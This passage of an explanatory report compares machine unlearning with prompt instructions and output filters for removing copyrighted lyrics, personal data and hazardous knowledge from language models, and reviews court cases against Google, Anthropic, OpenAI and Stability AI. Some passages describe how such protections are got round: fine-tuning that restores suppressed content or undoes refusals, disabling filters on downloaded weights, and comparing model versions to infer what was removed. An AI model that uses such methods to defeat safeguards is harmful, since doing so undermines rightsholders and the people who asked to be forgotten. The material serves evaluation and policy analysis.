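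Unlearning cannot stop a model from reproducing text that it retrieves from the web while answering. In Like Company v. Google, a case at the EU's highest court, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, found no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles. However, Gemini can retrieve news from the web while it answers, and Szpunar thinks that reusing press articles in this way can violate publishers' rights in some circumstances. To prevent such a violation, Google would have to restrict what Gemini retrieves or outputs.

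### Filters and unlearning compared

Thaker and colleagues tested prompts and filters on tasks that other researchers had designed for unlearning. They assumed that users can reach the model only through the provider's service and don't try to get around the protection.

#### Harry Potter

The first task is to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich, who created the task, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on text in which neutral predictions replaced those specific to the books. They found the neutral predictions using a dictionary of replacement words and a second model trained further on Harry Potter. Thaker and colleagues instead added two sentences to each prompt, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books and not to mention that it had unlearned anything.

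GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for how much familiarity with the books they showed. Adding the instruction halved the score of Llama 2 7B, a smaller drop than 20 steps of fine-tuning produced. The larger Llama 2 13B with the instruction did better than the smaller model after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the instruction did better than all the Llama models. The last two results compare different models, so they show that stronger models follow the instruction better, but not that an instruction beats fine-tuning on the same model.

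The instruction also affected unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. After 120 steps of fine-tuning, accuracy was still 55.7%. The instruction made little difference on two of the other three tests.

#### Invented authors

The second task, TOFU, is closer to a request for erasure. Its creators fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and the model must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. An instruction in the prompt had no effect here, so Thaker and colleagues checked the finished answers with four different filters. The first two used GPT-4 and an unmodified Llama 2 7B to judge whether the text contained information about any of the listed people. The third was Llama 2 7B with a small added classifier, trained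 on the task, and the fourth searched for the authors' names.

The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer. The second is the share of questions about other authors that it answered correctly.

| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
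| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with trained classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Search for names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

Searching for names worked very well because nearly every question names exactly one author. Unlike the search for Brian Hood, it caused no false blocks, because none of the other authors triggered it. Real requests rarely follow this pattern, and even here the search missed 8% of the answers about 20 authors, or about 32 of 400.

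As requests accumulate, a filter can block many harmless answers. With 10 names on its list, the unmodified Llama filter blocked about nine tenths of them. The added classifier, trained on a single graphics card, solved most of this problem, but Thaker and colleagues needed a new classifier for each list. They suggest that fine-tuning may be preferable when there are many requests. A company could also use a filter until the next fine-tuned model is ready.

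The filter can create a privacy problem. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could not simply send every answer to an outside company's model for checking. And the operator of a name filter has to keep a list of the names to block, even though the people on it asked to be forgotten.

Thaker and colleagues also found a flaw in one of TOFU's measures of forgetting. Roughly, it divides the average probability of wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer:

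truth ratio = P(wrong) / P(correct).

A higher ratio means the model has forgotten more. Most of the correct answers contain the author's name, so the name filter gives them a probability of zero and the ratio is undefined.

#### Expert knowledge about weapons

The third task, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. A filter cannot assess a one-letter answer, so Thaker and colleagues checked the questions instead. They used Llama 2 7B to check first whether a question concerned a subject such as biology or computer science, and then whether it would suit a general college exam. If the question was on one of these subjects but did not suit an exam, they instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

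The table compares this filter with a prompt instruction and with SSD and RMU, two methods that change the weights. Scores in the first three columns should fall towards 25%, the score for guessing, and scores in the last two should stay high.

| Method | Biology, dangerous | Cybersecurity, dangerous | Chemistry, dangerous | Virology, ordinary | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
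| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
| Filter on questions | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 48.2% | 56.6% |

RMU nearly eliminated the model's advantage over guessing on the dangerous biology questions, while the filter left more than half of it. But RMU also reduced the model to guessing on ordinary virology, whereas the filtered model kept most of that knowledge, even though the filter had no training on the subject. RMU was much better at enforcing a hard rule against dangerous answers in biology and cybersecurity, but the filtered model would have been much more useful to a medical student.

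The methods also fail differently. Thaker and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to forget a subject were more likely to make things up about it, while models instructed by prompt more often refused to answer. A filter can return a fixed refusal. If a company responds to an erasure request by fine-tuning a model to forget someone's real date of birth, and the model then invents another, the company could face a complaint like noyb's.

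### Whether unlearning lasts

All three tasks evaluate only a model's outputs, so they cannot show whether the information has been removed from the weights or is only harder to extract. Thaker and colleagues cite evidence that it can remain, a study in which researchers could still get the fine-tuned Harry Potter model to produce information about the books.

The survey *SoK* (2025) finds that thorough removal is still difficult and that complete, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Removal often requires changing all of the weights, which is hard in a large model and can make the model less useful. The survey therefore describes suppression as the more practical choice. A developer can suppress content by altering the prompt, the model's internal activity or the scores of the possible next tokens. *GUARD* acts while the model writes, as constrained decoding does.

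A stricter test of unlearning would train the model further and check whether the lyrics return. Suppose a model has unlearned 20 songs, and someone fine-tunes it on the lyrics of five of them. If it can then recite lines from the other 15, those lines must still have been in the weights, since the new training data did not contain them. The test should also include fine-tuning on harmless data, which can undo a chatbot's refusals and might undo unlearning that had only hidden the lyrics. A model retrained without the songs would have no lyrics to recover, unless the developer had missed some copies.

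### Song lyrics and images in court

Courts have had to decide whether the law applies to a model's outputs, its weights or both. If it applies only to the outputs, a good filter may be enough to comply.

#### Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023, several music publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. They asked the court to order Anthropic to keep its existing protections against reproducing lyrics and not to train future models on the publishers' lyrics. The two sides settled the first request in the *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which a federal judge in California signed on 2 January 2025.

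Anthropic agreed to keep its "guardrails" on current models and to apply similar ones to the input and output of new models. Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics still get past them, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or state that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the court.

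The agreement provides for maintaining and repairing the guardrails, and it sets no maximum miss rate. A program can search an answer for a long run of words from a known song, but the agreement also lets the publishers complain about partial reproductions and new works based on a song. Deciding whether a parody or a loose translation is covered requires judgement.

The agreement left the dispute about training open. In March 2026, the publishers asked the judge to rule that Anthropic had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that users were responsible for any lyrics in the outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment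 against the music publishers* (2026).

At a hearing in October, the judge seemed open to the fair-use defence and suggested that it might also cover lyrics that mix several songs (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At another hearing on 30 October, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*). Until a court decides which kinds are unlawful, nobody can fully specify the filter. In November, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 further songs but allowed them to amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

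#### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that "both the memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction of the lyrics in answers infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports.

On this reasoning, a perfect output filter would prevent ChatGPT from displaying the lyrics, but OpenAI would still have an unlawful copy in the model's weights. OpenAI would need a licence, a model trained without the songs, or a form of unlearning that removed them from the weights. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model but still required them to prevent further infringements.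 The law firm expects that companies may have to combine filters with licences or retraining for future versions.

The ruling is not final. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. GEMA also won most of a case against the AI music company Suno, in a ruling that is not final either. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), the Munich court ruled on 31 July 2026 that Suno may not reproduce certain songs or use them for training without permission.

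According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the Munich judges had expected the Like Company case to clarify the European rules. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, recommends that the EU court reject the questions about training as hypothetical. If the court does so, its decision will not settle whether memorised text counts as a copy.

#### Getty v. Stability AI

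A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy", which would have made importing or distributing it unlawful in some circumstances.

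The judge held that it was not. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns the model learned during training. On this view, the weights contain no copy for a company to remove, and the remaining question is what the model outputs.

The two rulings apply different laws to different facts. In GEMA's case, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics, which is evidence that the model had memorised them. A large model can memorise a popular lyric almost word for word while retaining only general patterns from most of its other training material. A court could therefore treat the weights as a copy of the lyric but not of that other material.

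The English ruling may also change. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Weights that anyone can download

What the weights contain matters more once a developer releases them. A provider that runs a model on its own server can filter every answer before the user receives it. It can't do this when someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer. The developer can include a filter with the download, but the user can disable it. If a court treated the weights themselves as an unlawful copy, distributing them could break the law even if every user kept the filter.

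Unlearning remains in effect when the weights are copied, but only in the version that the developer has changed. Thaker and colleagues point out that unlearning may be pointless if an earlier version is already public, because nobody can remove the data from copies that people have downloaded. The older version also makes the new one easier to attack, since someone could ask both the same questions and use the differences to work out what the developer had tried to remove. Thaker and colleagues note that such comparisons may be possible even when users can reach a model only through the provider's service.

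Users of released weights can also fine-tune them, so a developer has to expect some users to repeat the test with the 20 songs. If the developer does not want to distribute certain song lyrics or personal data, it therefore has to keep them out of the training data from the first release. When a removal request arrives later, the developer can correct the next version and ask users to switch to it, but it cannot make them delete the old one.
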